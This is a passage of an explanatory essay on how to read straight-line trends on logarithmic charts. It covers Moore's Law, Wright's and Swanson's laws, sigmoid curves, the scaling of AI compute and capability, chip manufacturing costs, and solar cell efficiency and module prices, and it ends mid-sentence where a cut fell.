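# Straight-line trends in technology and AI: Moore's Law, solar power, pretraining perplexity and what they can forecast

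## What a straight line on a logarithmic chart says

A log-linear trend appears as a straight line on a chart when one or both axes are logarithmic. An early and famous example is Moore's Law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip and is named after a forecast Gordon Moore made in 1965. Economists have found similar trends in the prices of solar panels, chemicals and aircraft. Machine-learning researchers now plot them for perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the next piece of text, and for the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Many of these trends have held for years, some for decades, so people extend the lines to make forecasts.

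People use the phrase "a straight line" for quite different relations. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, remarked that his law had come to mean nearly anything about semiconductors that looks straight on semi-log paper. Which axis is logarithmic matters a great deal and is easy to miss.

### Time along the bottom, a logarithmic scale up the side

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year therefore rises the same distance every year, which makes a straight line. This is an exponential trend, y = A·e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln A + gt, a line with slope g. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.69/g.

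Two points on the line are enough to calculate the growth rate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tracks the size of the largest AI data center, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The record was 100,000 on September 2, 2024 and 760,000 on May 28, 2026, a 7.6-fold rise in 20.8 months. Since 2 to the power 2.93 is 7.6, the record doubled 2.93 times, or once every 7.1 months. That is a factor of 3.2 a year. Epoch AI also gives a doubling time of seven months. But with few points, the result depends on the choice of endpoints. If we start from the previous record holder, a Google site with 80,000 on August 11, 2024, the same arithmetic gives 6.6 months.

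A slope can also change, and a single line drawn through the whole period then gives the wrong growth rate both before and after the change. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, doubling in under five months, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

A logarithmic axis helps people see where exponential growth is heading. In an experiment with epidemic curves reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, participants found growth of around 31% easier to anticipate on a logarithmic scale, because they only had to continue a straight line.

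### Both axes logarithmic

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Taking logarithms of y = a·x^(−b) gives ln y = ln a − b·ln x, so a power law plots as a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic.

The best-known case in technology is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 based on the costs of building airplanes. Under this law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) converts the exponent b into a cost reduction per doubling of 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

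Each doubling of total production takes more units than the last. If every doubling brings a 20% saving, a factory that has made 100 units must make another 100 for the first saving and another 51,200 for the tenth. Time is not on either axis, so a power law can't predict dates without an assumption about how fast production will grow.

### Only the horizontal axis logarithmic

The third kind of chart has an ordinary vertical axis, usually a test score, and a logarithmic horizontal axis, usually computing power. A straight line here means score = s + k·log10(C), where C is compute, s the score at one unit of compute and k the number of points that each tenfold increase buys. Suppose k is 10. Then going from 40 to 50 points takes ten times the compute, going on to 60 takes ten times as much again, and each equal gain costs ten times more than the last. (With a steeper line, 20 points per tenfold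 increase, the multiplier for ten points would be about 3.2. It is still a multiplier.)

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord named charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis "log-x charts" and warned against misreading them. OpenAI had introduced its reasoning model o1 with log-x charts showing that accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily with the compute used for training and for answering. A straight line on such a chart makes severely diminishing returns look like healthy progress, whereas one on the Moore's Law chart makes explosive growth look modest.

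Ord notes that one expects exponentially rising costs from brute force. He compares o1 with *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Its charts also look nearly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%, and bend into an S only at the ends. So the straightness of o1's line cannot show that o1 does better than repeated attempts, though Ord guesses that o1 does. A steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score, would impress him.

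Ord's main example was a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, on which o1 scored up to 32% and its successor o3, released months later, reached 88%. The 88% run used more than 1,000 times the compute of o1's cheapest setting and cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would do each task for $3. Ord assumed that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take about five years. That now looks too slow. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a thousandfold reduction would take between one year and a little over three. The argument about the shape of the curve doesn't depend on how fast prices fall.

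*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that returns are logarithmic but objects that the value of a higher score may jump at certain thresholds. If a $100,000 query can settle an open research problem and a $100 query cannot, the buyer may not care about the shape of the curve between those prices.

Suppose that compute itself grows exponentially with time. Its logarithm then rises in a straight line, so the score rises by the same number of points every year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the score would rise by about 7 points a year for as long as developers keep up that pace. Plotted against time, it would form a straight line even without a logarithmic axis.

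### Why Moore's Law and Wright's law can look the same

The same substitution explains why two different theories of technology costs fit many of the same records. Forecasters often use "Moore's Law" in a general sense, for any cost that falls exponentially with time. Wright's law instead ties cost to production, so progress depends on making things rather than on the passage of time.

Write c for unit cost and x for cumulative output. Wright's law is

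c = a·x^(−b).

Let output grow exponentially at rate g from a starting value x₀:

x = x₀·e^(gt).

Put the second line into the first:

c = a·(x₀·e^(gt))^(−b) = (a·x₀^(−b))·e^(−bgt).

If cost is proportional to output raised to the power −b, and output grows exponentially at rate g, then cost falls exponentially at rate b times g. This is Moore's Law in the general sense. Devendra Sahal pointed out the connection in 1979. For example, if each doubling of output cuts cost by 20% and output doubles every two years, cost falls by about 10.6% a year. The cost series alone cannot show whether time or production caused the fall.

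Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked the relation on 62 technologies. For each technology, they fitted Wright's exponent directly and also calculated it from the growth rates of cost and output alone. The two values were nearly always close. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

That regularity helps with forecasting but not with finding the cause. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two laws are observationally equivalent when cumulative output grows at a constant rate. Data can distinguish them only if growth in output fluctuates a good deal, which it typically doesn't. Lower prices may also cause higher output, rather than the reverse, because cheaper products sell more. *Quantitative empirical trends in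 technical performance*, a study of 28 technologies, describes Wright's law as a by-product of Moore's when engineers keep changing the design, but allows that experience curves may suit a single design in a single factory.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Suppose cumulative output is 100 units and has been doubling every two years, which implies that about 29 units were made in the latest year. If production then stays at 29 units a year, the next doubling takes 3.4 years and the one after it 6.8. Under Wright's law the fall in cost slows accordingly, while under Moore's law it continues at 10.6% a year.

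### The early part of a sigmoid

Few quantities can grow exponentially forever. A common alternative is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, passes an inflection point where growth begins to slow, and flattens towards a ceiling. In the standard version, called the logistic curve, a quantity y grows at a rate of k·y·(1 − y/L), where k is a constant and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the growth rate is approximately k·y, which is exponential growth.

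Three invented quantities each start at 1 and double every year at first. One has no ceiling, and the others follow logistic curves with ceilings of 100,000 and 1,000.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |
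| 14 | 16,384 | 14,078 | 943 |

At year 4 the lowest curve is 1.5% below the exponential, a gap smaller than almost any real measurement error. By year 10 it has fallen to half the exponential's value. The percentage shortfall is roughly the percentage of the ceiling already reached, so with measurement errors of 5%, the bend can't be detected until the quantity has passed about a twentieth of its ceiling. If the quantity doubles yearly, that happens a little over four years before the inflection point.

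*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that better data may not reveal where exponential growth will level off. It constructs curves that are purely exponential up to half the ceiling and then slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that point cannot distinguish one ceiling from another. Assuming a logistic curve makes the ceiling calculable in principle, but the resulting precision is spurious because the early data never showed that the process was logistic.

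This is as much a problem for pessimists as for optimists. Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasters who fit sigmoids to unfinished growth typically place the inflection point close to the present. In their simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving later along with the date of the forecast, until the real one arrived. A July 2020 paper predicted that COVID-19 infections worldwide would eventually total 14.12 million, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

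### The same intuition about AI

Joel Becker's *Straight lines on graphs* describes an intuition many AI forecasters now share, that AI progress is "remarkably regular over time" as well as fast. Becker works at METR, which measures AI systems by their time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. He thinks people rarely reason their way to the intuition and instead notice that the lines predicted the future better than they did. He assumes, though not literally, that abilities differ widely in level but improve at similar rates, doubling every three to seven months, and he offers the post as illustration more than evidence. He also doubts that advances in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) explain the apparent speed-up in METR's trend around 2024, partly because some 20 effective data points are too few to reliably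 tell a break from noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting rival curves to four measures of capability and scoring each curve on data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, so the slope may change even if AI progress is regular.

### Three questions for every trend

A straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't show whether the plotted quantity is a physical count or a statistical estimate, what drives it, or what known limits it has. Whether experience with transistors or solar panels carries over to AI depends on these facts.

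Transistors can be counted, so doubling their number has a clear meaning. An ability score depends on a scale that analysts choose when they compute it from test results. If a model family scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, another analyst could report 10 to the power of each score and get 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 from the same answers, with the models in the same order. The first series is a straight line on an ordinary chart and the second is exponential, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which one shows the true pace.

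Something other than the passage of time must drive a trend. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay on reinforcement learning, argues that steady AI progress is the sum of many hard-won advances. Each one looks to the people working on it as though it should push progress above the trend, but without these advances progress would have fallen below it. New advances keep coming because effort grows exponentially, so anyone who extends the line is also assuming that effort will keep growing. The essay acknowledges that the trend could be a sigmoid or could steepen, and says that perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years have massively broken it.

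As the table above shows, evidence of a limit has to come from outside the data. Sometimes the limit is easy to find. A test score can't exceed 100%, for example, although we can infer little from this about how far the underlying ability can improve. In other cases, we know that a limit exists but not where it is. Oil is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues recount that forecasters went on announcing an imminent peak for decades while production kept rising.

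## Moore's Law: transistors per chip since 1965

The chips used to track Moore's Law have changed. Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast was about the chips with the lowest cost per component, while most charts today show the chips with the most transistors.

### Five points and a ten-year forecast

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) considered how many components a circuit should have to minimize the cost of each one. At first, adding components makes each one cheaper, because the silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold five components or ten. But a circuit with more components is more likely to contain a fatal defect, and beyond a certain size the cost of discarded circuits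 exceeds the savings. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make.

He wrote that the number at the cheapest point had roughly doubled every year. His graph had five unlabelled points, and nobody published the names of the devices for more than half a century. David Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified them with the help of an old memo. The list below follows EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*. The dates are approximate, and the 1963 device is Laws's best guess.

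| Year | Fairchild device | Components | Doublings since 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 0 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 2.8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 4.2 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop (stores one bit) | 34 | 5.1 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 5.9 |

That is just under six doublings in six years. Six doublings would give 64 components in 1965, and ten more would give 65,536 in 1975, which is where Moore's forecast of 65,000 comes from.

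Growth within the series was slowing. The count rose 2.6-fold from 1962 to 1963, then 1.9-fold, then 1.7-fold, which a forecaster could have read as a sigmoid. With only five points and uncertain dates, both the slowdown and the straightness of the line are weak evidence.

Harry Knowles of Westinghouse made a bolder forecast than Moore's. In 1964 he told a conference that a single wafer (the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make chips) would hold 250,000 logic gates by 1974. Moore was in the audience and thought this ridiculous, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*. Moore later said he had only wanted to convey that the technology had a future, and he called his own forecast a lucky guess. He had predicted that the number of components per chip would double ten times in ten years, a thousandfold increase. It doubled nine times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better,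 Cheaper Chips*, so his forecast was too high by a factor of two.

### Why Moore halved the pace in 1975

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, broke the growth since 1959 into its parts. Doubling every year for 16 years had multiplied the number of components on a chip by about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", which mostly meant removing wasted space between components.

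Larger chips had contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness about 6.7. Moore saw no reason for the first two to slow down soon, but he thought cleverness was nearly used up. The densest memory chip of 1975 had so little wasted space left that he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 1.7 years. Moore forecast a slightly slower pace, with a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

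Moore could foresee this change, which was not visible in the graph, because he knew which factors produced the growth and that one of them had a limit.

Moore attributed the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months, to Dave House of Intel, and complained, "I never said 18 months." House reasoned that chips would have more transistors and that the transistors would also be faster, so computer performance would double sooner than the transistor count.

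### From 2,300 transistors to 4 trillion

The two-year version has held up well. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and an Intel server chip of 2014 had over 5 billion, according to The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble*. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) gives 208 billion for Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 AI chip, and 336 billion for its successor, Rubin. The largest chip of 2026, Cerebras' WSE-3 Turbo, has 4 trillion, according to the company's *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026).

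| Chip | Year | Transistors | Doublings since 1971 | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | – | – |
| Intel Xeon E5 | 2014 | 5 billion | 21.1 | 2.0 years |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 208 billion | 26.4 | 2.0 years |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 336 billion | 27.1 | 2.0 years |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 2026 | 4 trillion | 30.7 | 1.8 years |

Doubling the 4004's transistor count every two years gives a prediction of 218 billion for 2024, within 5% of Blackwell's actual count. The close match is partly luck, because it depends on what counts as a chip. Blackwell consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and each die has 104 billion transistors, about half the prediction.

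Counting one die instead of two hardly affects the slope over 53 years. It removes one doubling out of 26, which raises the average doubling time from 2.0 years to 2.1. Over a short period, the same ambiguity would obscure the trend. Rubin has only 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, and at that rate a doubling would take nearly three years, but the two years between them are too short to say much about whether the pace has changed.

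Chip designers join dies together because a lithography machine, which prints the circuit, can expose only a limited area at a time. Nvidia says each of Rubin's two dies is as large as that limit allows. The same was true of Blackwell, so Rubin's extra transistors must come almost entirely from packing them more tightly. Adding more dies would raise the count without packing transistors more tightly. Four of Rubin's dies would hold 672 billion transistors, and Nvidia had planned a four-die version called Rubin Ultra. It reportedly dropped that design in favor of two dies because of concerns about manufacturing (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*).

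Cerebras made a single 46,225-square-millimeter chip out of almost an entire wafer. A chip that size is certain to contain defects, which by Moore's 1965 reasoning should make it unworkable. Cerebras includes spare cores and connections so that the chip can switch off faulty parts and route data around them.

Because these giant chips all have the same area, their transistor counts differ only because of density, the number of transistors per square millimeter. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* reports 26 million per square millimeter for the first version, in 2019, and slightly more than double that, 56 million, for the second, in 2021. The WSE-3 Turbo has 87 million, an increase of only about 54% in the five years since. Part of this slowdown was Cerebras's choice. ServeTheHome lists the Turbo with the same manufacturing process and transistor count as the earlier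 WSE-3 but twice the computing speed, an improvement that a chart of transistor counts would not show.

### Lithography and Dennard scaling

Chipmakers print circuits layer by layer. They shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, then use solvents to etch the pattern. If they halve the width of the lines and the gaps between them, a transistor takes up a quarter of the area. To fit twice as many transistors in the same area, they only need to shrink both by about 30%, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

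Light can't draw details much smaller than about half its wavelength, as a 2023 overview in Asterisk explains, so manufacturers have moved to ever shorter wavelengths at enormous expense. The Dutch company ASML reportedly charged $275 million for the first of its latest machines, according to The Chip Letter.

For decades, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and reduced the power it used. In their 1974 paper *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how a transistor's properties change as it shrinks. Engineers now call the result Dennard scaling.

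Suppose that engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor k. The energy needed to switch it is proportional to C·V², where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) and V is the voltage. Both fall by a factor of k, so the energy falls by k³. The transistor can switch k times as often, and k² times as many transistors fit into the same area. The heat from each square millimeter therefore changes by a factor of

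k² × k × 1/k³ = 1.

Power per unit of area stays the same. With k = 1.4, each new generation had twice as many transistors running 40% faster, and the chip got no hotter. Moore had already noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit of area.

### The clock stopped and the count went on

According to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, processor clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second) rose from tens of thousands to about 3 billion, while supply voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. Both then leveled off.

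The trouble was that transistors leak a little current even when switched off, and they leak much more if engineers lower the voltage at which they switch on. This effect depends on temperature and doesn't shrink along with the transistor. The insulating layer inside the transistor had also become so thin that current leaked through it, which happens when the layer is less than about seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026).

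If the voltage can't fall, the switching energy falls only by a factor of k, and the heat per square millimeter rises by a factor of k² × k × 1/k = k². With k = 1.4, the heat doubles in every generation. Even if the clock speed stays the same, it rises by 40%. Designers stopped raising the clock speed and used the extra transistors for more parallel processor cores. Asterisk dates the plateau in clock speed to 2004 and Shape of Code to 2007.

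Engineers had known about this obstacle for decades. Dennard's 1974 paper warned that leakage would not scale as desired, as *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out, and a 1995 paper he wrote with two colleagues explained the problem at greater length. Yet the industry's official forecasts of clock speed did not become much more pessimistic until the 2007 edition, after speeds had already plateaued. A chart of past clock speeds would not have helped, because speeds rose steeply until shortly before the plateau.

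Transistor counts and clock speed, whose growth had the same cause, thus diverged in the mid-2000s. Until then, "Moore's Law" was accurate as a description of either one. Since then, extending the old trends would have predicted transistor counts about right but overestimated clock speed by a large and growing factor.

### How a forecast became a timetable

None of this physics explains why the count doubled every two years rather than every one or four. It kept that pace partly because the industry adopted the forecast as a plan.

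A new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many suppliers, all ready at about the same time. The analyst Dan Hutcheson recalls in Slashdot's *Transistors Will Stop Shrinking in 2021, Moore's Law Roadmap Predicts* that suppliers in the early 1990s struggled to find out what chipmakers would need. American chipmakers began to draw up joint roadmaps to set priorities for limited research budgets. These led to an international version in 1998, which listed the improvements the industry would need and when. Its central assumption was that transistors would keep shrinking about every two years.

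The roadmap made it risky for a company to move faster or slower than it planned. A company that planned for slower progress expected to fall behind its competitors, which is why IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company that wanted to go faster would have found that its suppliers weren't ready. According to The Chip Letter, chipmakers that aimed too high might also have failed to deliver, while chips that improved too little would not have attracted enough buyers to pay for the next generation.

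It is hard to establish how much the plan mattered, since there is no chip industry that developed without Moore's Law to compare against. Clock speed provides a partial test, because the roadmap set targets for it too and the industry missed them badly once leakage got in the way. A shared target can keep progress regular while further progress is physically possible and somebody will pay for it, but it can't do much about a physical limit.

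Domain-b's *Limit to smallness spells obit for Moore's law* (2016) reported that the industry was about to publish its first roadmap that did not assume Moore's Law, which it did later that year. The last roadmap of the old series predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021, but allowed that chipmakers could stack them vertically instead. The comparison of Rubin with Blackwell shows that manufacturers were still fitting more transistors into the same area in 2026. The Intel engineer Mark Bohr joked that the end of Moore's Law was always ten years away, and forecasts of it have a poor record.

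### Density still rises, but cost no longer falls

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Moore's Law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then running Intel, said it was alive and well. Both claims had some support, because the number of transistors on the largest chips was still rising but the cost of each transistor had stopped falling.

Manufacturers call each generation of their production process a node and name it after a length, such as 5 nanometers. The names have little to do with the size of anything on the chip. The Chip Letter notes that neighboring transistor gates on a "5 nm" chip are 48 nm apart. So one can't calculate density from the name, and going from "3 nm" to "2 nm" does not mean that transistors shrink by a third.

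Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that works on stacked chips, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at the 28 nm node. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but others have reached the same conclusion. Milind Shah of Google said at a 2023 conference that the cost had been flat since 28 nm. Asterisk dates the turning point to 2011 and cites estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost has risen since then.

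More recent figures suggest that the increase is now steep. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models the cost of making a large AI chip at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. At its N5 node, a billion transistors cost about $5.40. At A16, three generations later, the estimate is about $11, within a range from the high single digits to the low teens. A chip with as many transistors as Rubin would cost about $1,800 to make at the N5 price and about $3,700 at the A16 price. Bajarin pieced the estimate together from incomplete data and trusts the upward slope more than the exact level.

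Wafer prices support the same conclusion. According to a 2025 report described in Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, TSMC's 2 nm wafers would cost $30,000 each, about 66% more than its 3 nm wafers. Design & Reuse put the price of the 3 nm wafers at about $20,000, which makes the increase about 50%. In either case, the number of working transistors per wafer would have to grow by the same percentage to keep the cost per transistor constant.

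The increase comes mainly from the rising cost of factories. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at the newest nodes. A new transistor design and a new way of supplying power from the back of the chip have also made much existing equipment useless. Chipmakers continue because AI companies will pay the higher price. Bajarin thinks that without AI, progress at the leading edge would have slowed drastically or paused.

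Moore's 1965 graph showed the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. If newer processes make transistors more expensive, that number stops growing, however many transistors the largest chips have. According to Asterisk, density at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago. The table above instead shows the number of transistors on the largest chips that someone was willing to buy, which has kept growing at almost the same pace.

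Transistors may not shrink much further. Asterisk cites two limits. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the current roadmap, expected printing with light to reach its limit around 2029. A 2015 paper put the smallest reliable silicon transistor gate at 4 to 5 nm, because random heat would start to flip transistors with smaller gates. Asterisk expected the industry to reach that size by 2030. Stacking transistors in layers could still raise the number per chip after that, and other materials might allow smaller gates.

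### Eighteen times as many researchers

A steady doubling time makes it tempting to think that each doubling was about as hard as the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this kind of assumption across several industries, products and firms. They write growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

The growth rate under Moore's Law stayed roughly constant, but by the time of the study, achieving it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity must therefore have fallen to less than one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The real decline may be smaller, because some of the additional researchers presumably worked on goals other than density, such as lower power consumption. However, it would have to be far smaller to overturn the conclusion that productivity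 fell sharply.

Suppose that the industry had only as many researchers as in the early 1970s and asked them to improve on recent chips. At the lower productivity, a doubling would take them at least 36 years instead of two. (This doesn't tell us where chips would be today if the workforce had never grown. Progress would have been slower, and many of the easier improvements would still be waiting.)

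The line therefore stayed straight because the industry offset growing difficulty with more research. Its roadmap set the pace, and companies hired as many researchers as they needed to keep up. If they treated that pace as given, the growing difficulty would show up in their research budgets and not in the number of transistors. Chip factories also became more expensive. A rule of thumb known as Rock's law holds that the cost of a factory doubles every four years, and for a long time growing sales covered the increase.

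A forecaster can therefore check research effort as well as the transistor line itself. Research effort rose 18-fold over a little more than four decades, doubling about once every ten years. If transistor growth continues to require that rate of increase, extending the line from 2026 to 2036 means predicting that the industry will double its research effort again and that its customers will keep paying for transistors that no longer get cheaper.

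## Solar power: cell efficiency, module prices and deployment forecasts

On the largest chips, transistor counts kept rising after the cost per transistor stopped falling. Solar power has followed nearly the opposite pattern, with efficiency rising slowly while cost fell sharply. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives figures for silicon solar modules, or panels, from 1980 to 2012. The share of sunlight a typical module turned into electricity rose from 8% to 15.2%. Module cost per watt fell by a factor of 27, from $29.07 to $1.08 in 2015 dollars. A typical factory's yearly output grew from 1 megawatt to 1,000.

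People who cite "solar energy efficiency" as an example of exponential progress may mean different quantities. Taken literally, the phrase means the share of sunlight converted to electricity, which has never grown fast and has a known ceiling. More often they mean the price of modules or the amount of solar power installed worldwide each year. Of the three, only prices and installations have produced the famous straight lines on logarithmic charts.

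### Cell efficiency and its ceiling

A solar cell is a semiconductor in which light frees electrons. A photon (a particle of light) can free an electron only if it carries at least a certain energy, called the band gap, which is about 1.1 electronvolts in silicon. A photon with more energy than that still frees only one electron, and the surplus becomes heat, so a violet photon of 3 electronvolts loses nearly two-thirds of its energy. A material with a larger band gap loses less energy as heat from each photon it absorbs, but it absorbs fewer photons. Some freed electrons also drop back and give off light, which no design can entirely prevent.

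In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser worked out how to calculate the maximum efficiency of a solar cell with a single junction, meaning one light-absorbing semiconductor. This Shockley-Queisser limit is 33.7%, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026). Silicon's limit is somewhat lower, partly because its band gap is not quite ideal.

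A tandem cell gets past the 33.7% limit by stacking two junctions. The upper layer is a perovskite, one of a family of crystals whose band gap engineers can adjust. If they set it at 1.7 electronvolts, the violet photon loses 1.3 electronvolts as heat instead of 1.9, while red and near-infrared light passes through to the silicon below. The physics behind the limit still applies to each layer, but each absorbs the part of the spectrum it converts more efficiently. The theoretical maximum for such a pair is about 43%.

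The US National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, tracks record solar cell efficiencies. Its *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* goes back to 1976 and covers about 28 kinds of cell. The chart includes only results that a recognized independent laboratory has confirmed at 25°C under a standard spectrum of light.

The Chinese manufacturer Longi set the recent records for both silicon and tandem cells. pv magazine's *NREL updates interactive chart of solar cell efficiency* (2024) lists its best silicon cell at 27.09%, and pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2025) lists it at 27.81%. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026) reports that it had reached 28.13% by the summer of 2026. The tandem record rose from 33.9% in November 2023 to 34.6% in June 2024, and then, via 34.85% and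 35.2%, to 35.5% in July 2026.

The efficiency of tandem cells rose 1.6 percentage points in 32 months, or 0.6 points a year. At that pace they would reach their 43% ceiling around 2039. Fitting an exponential to the same two endpoints gives growth of 1.7% a year and a doubling time of 40 years, but doubling would take efficiency to 71%, which is physically impossible.

Such a short series can't distinguish a straight line from a gentle exponential. The figures that Kavlak and colleagues collected for typical modules cover a longer period, which makes the two easier to tell apart. Efficiency rose by 0.24 percentage points a year from 1980 to 2001 and by 0.20 from 2001 to 2012. That yearly gain was nearly constant, while the percentage growth rate fell from 2.3% to 1.4%. With only three data points, the evidence is limited, but the trend looks more linear than exponential.

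Records also overstate the efficiency of larger cells and modules, because small cells are easier to make well. The 2026 efficiency tables described in pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) list 35.2% for a tandem cell of 1 square centimeter, 34.3% for one of 261 square centimeters and 29.4% for a module of 1.7 square meters. A cell made of perovskite alone reached 28.0%, nearly matching silicon, but its area was only 0.05 square centimeters. The larger perovskite module in the same tables, at 0.72 square meters, reached 19.3%.

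### Swanson's law

Swanson's law, named after SunPower founder Richard Swanson, is the rule that solar module prices fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. It is Wright's law applied to solar modules. Kavlak and colleagues cite earlier studies that found roughly that rate from the 1970s on.

Each doubling at 20% leaves 80% of the previous price. Ten doublings therefore leave

0.8^10 = 0.107,

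or about 11% of the starting price, after output has grown 1,024-fold. On a module that started at $1, the first doubling saves 20 cents and the tenth saves less than 3. The result depends heavily on the percentage. At 15% per doubling, ten doublings leave about 20 cents of the original dollar, and at 25% they leave less than 6.

Since 2012, module prices have fallen much faster than Swanson's rate of 20% per doubling. Chinese export modules sold for $0.106 a watt in mid-November 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). That is about a tenth of the 2012 price of $1.08, a drop that would take more than ten doublings at Swanson's rate.

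Solar capacity can have doubled at most about 6.5 times since the end of 2012, when the world had roughly 100 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). The world added a record 655 GW in 2025, according to figures from the research firm BloombergNEF reported in pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). Adding that much in each of the 14 years since 2012 would have increased the total about 93-fold, which is 6.5 doublings. A tenfold fall in price over 6.5 doublings is a fall of about 30% per doubling. Actual additions were smaller, so there were fewer doublings and the price fell by more than 30% with each one.

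This compares a cost with a price, and the two can diverge. Kavlak and colleagues prefer costs because prices also reflect competition, and Chinese manufacturers have recently sold at a loss, as pv magazine's *European PV market faces potential 2026 price shock from China export tax* (2026) mentions. But to bring the rate back down to 20%, a module would have to cost at least $0.25 a watt to make, more than twice what it sells for. A forecaster who trusted the 20% line in 2012 would have been right about the direction and far too cautious about the size of the fall. (Economists have also run formal tests of solar price forecasts, along with those for dozens of other technologies.)

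### What made modules cheaper

Wright's law gives a percentage and no cause. To find the causes, Kavlak and colleagues wrote the cost of a watt as a formula, which in simplified form is

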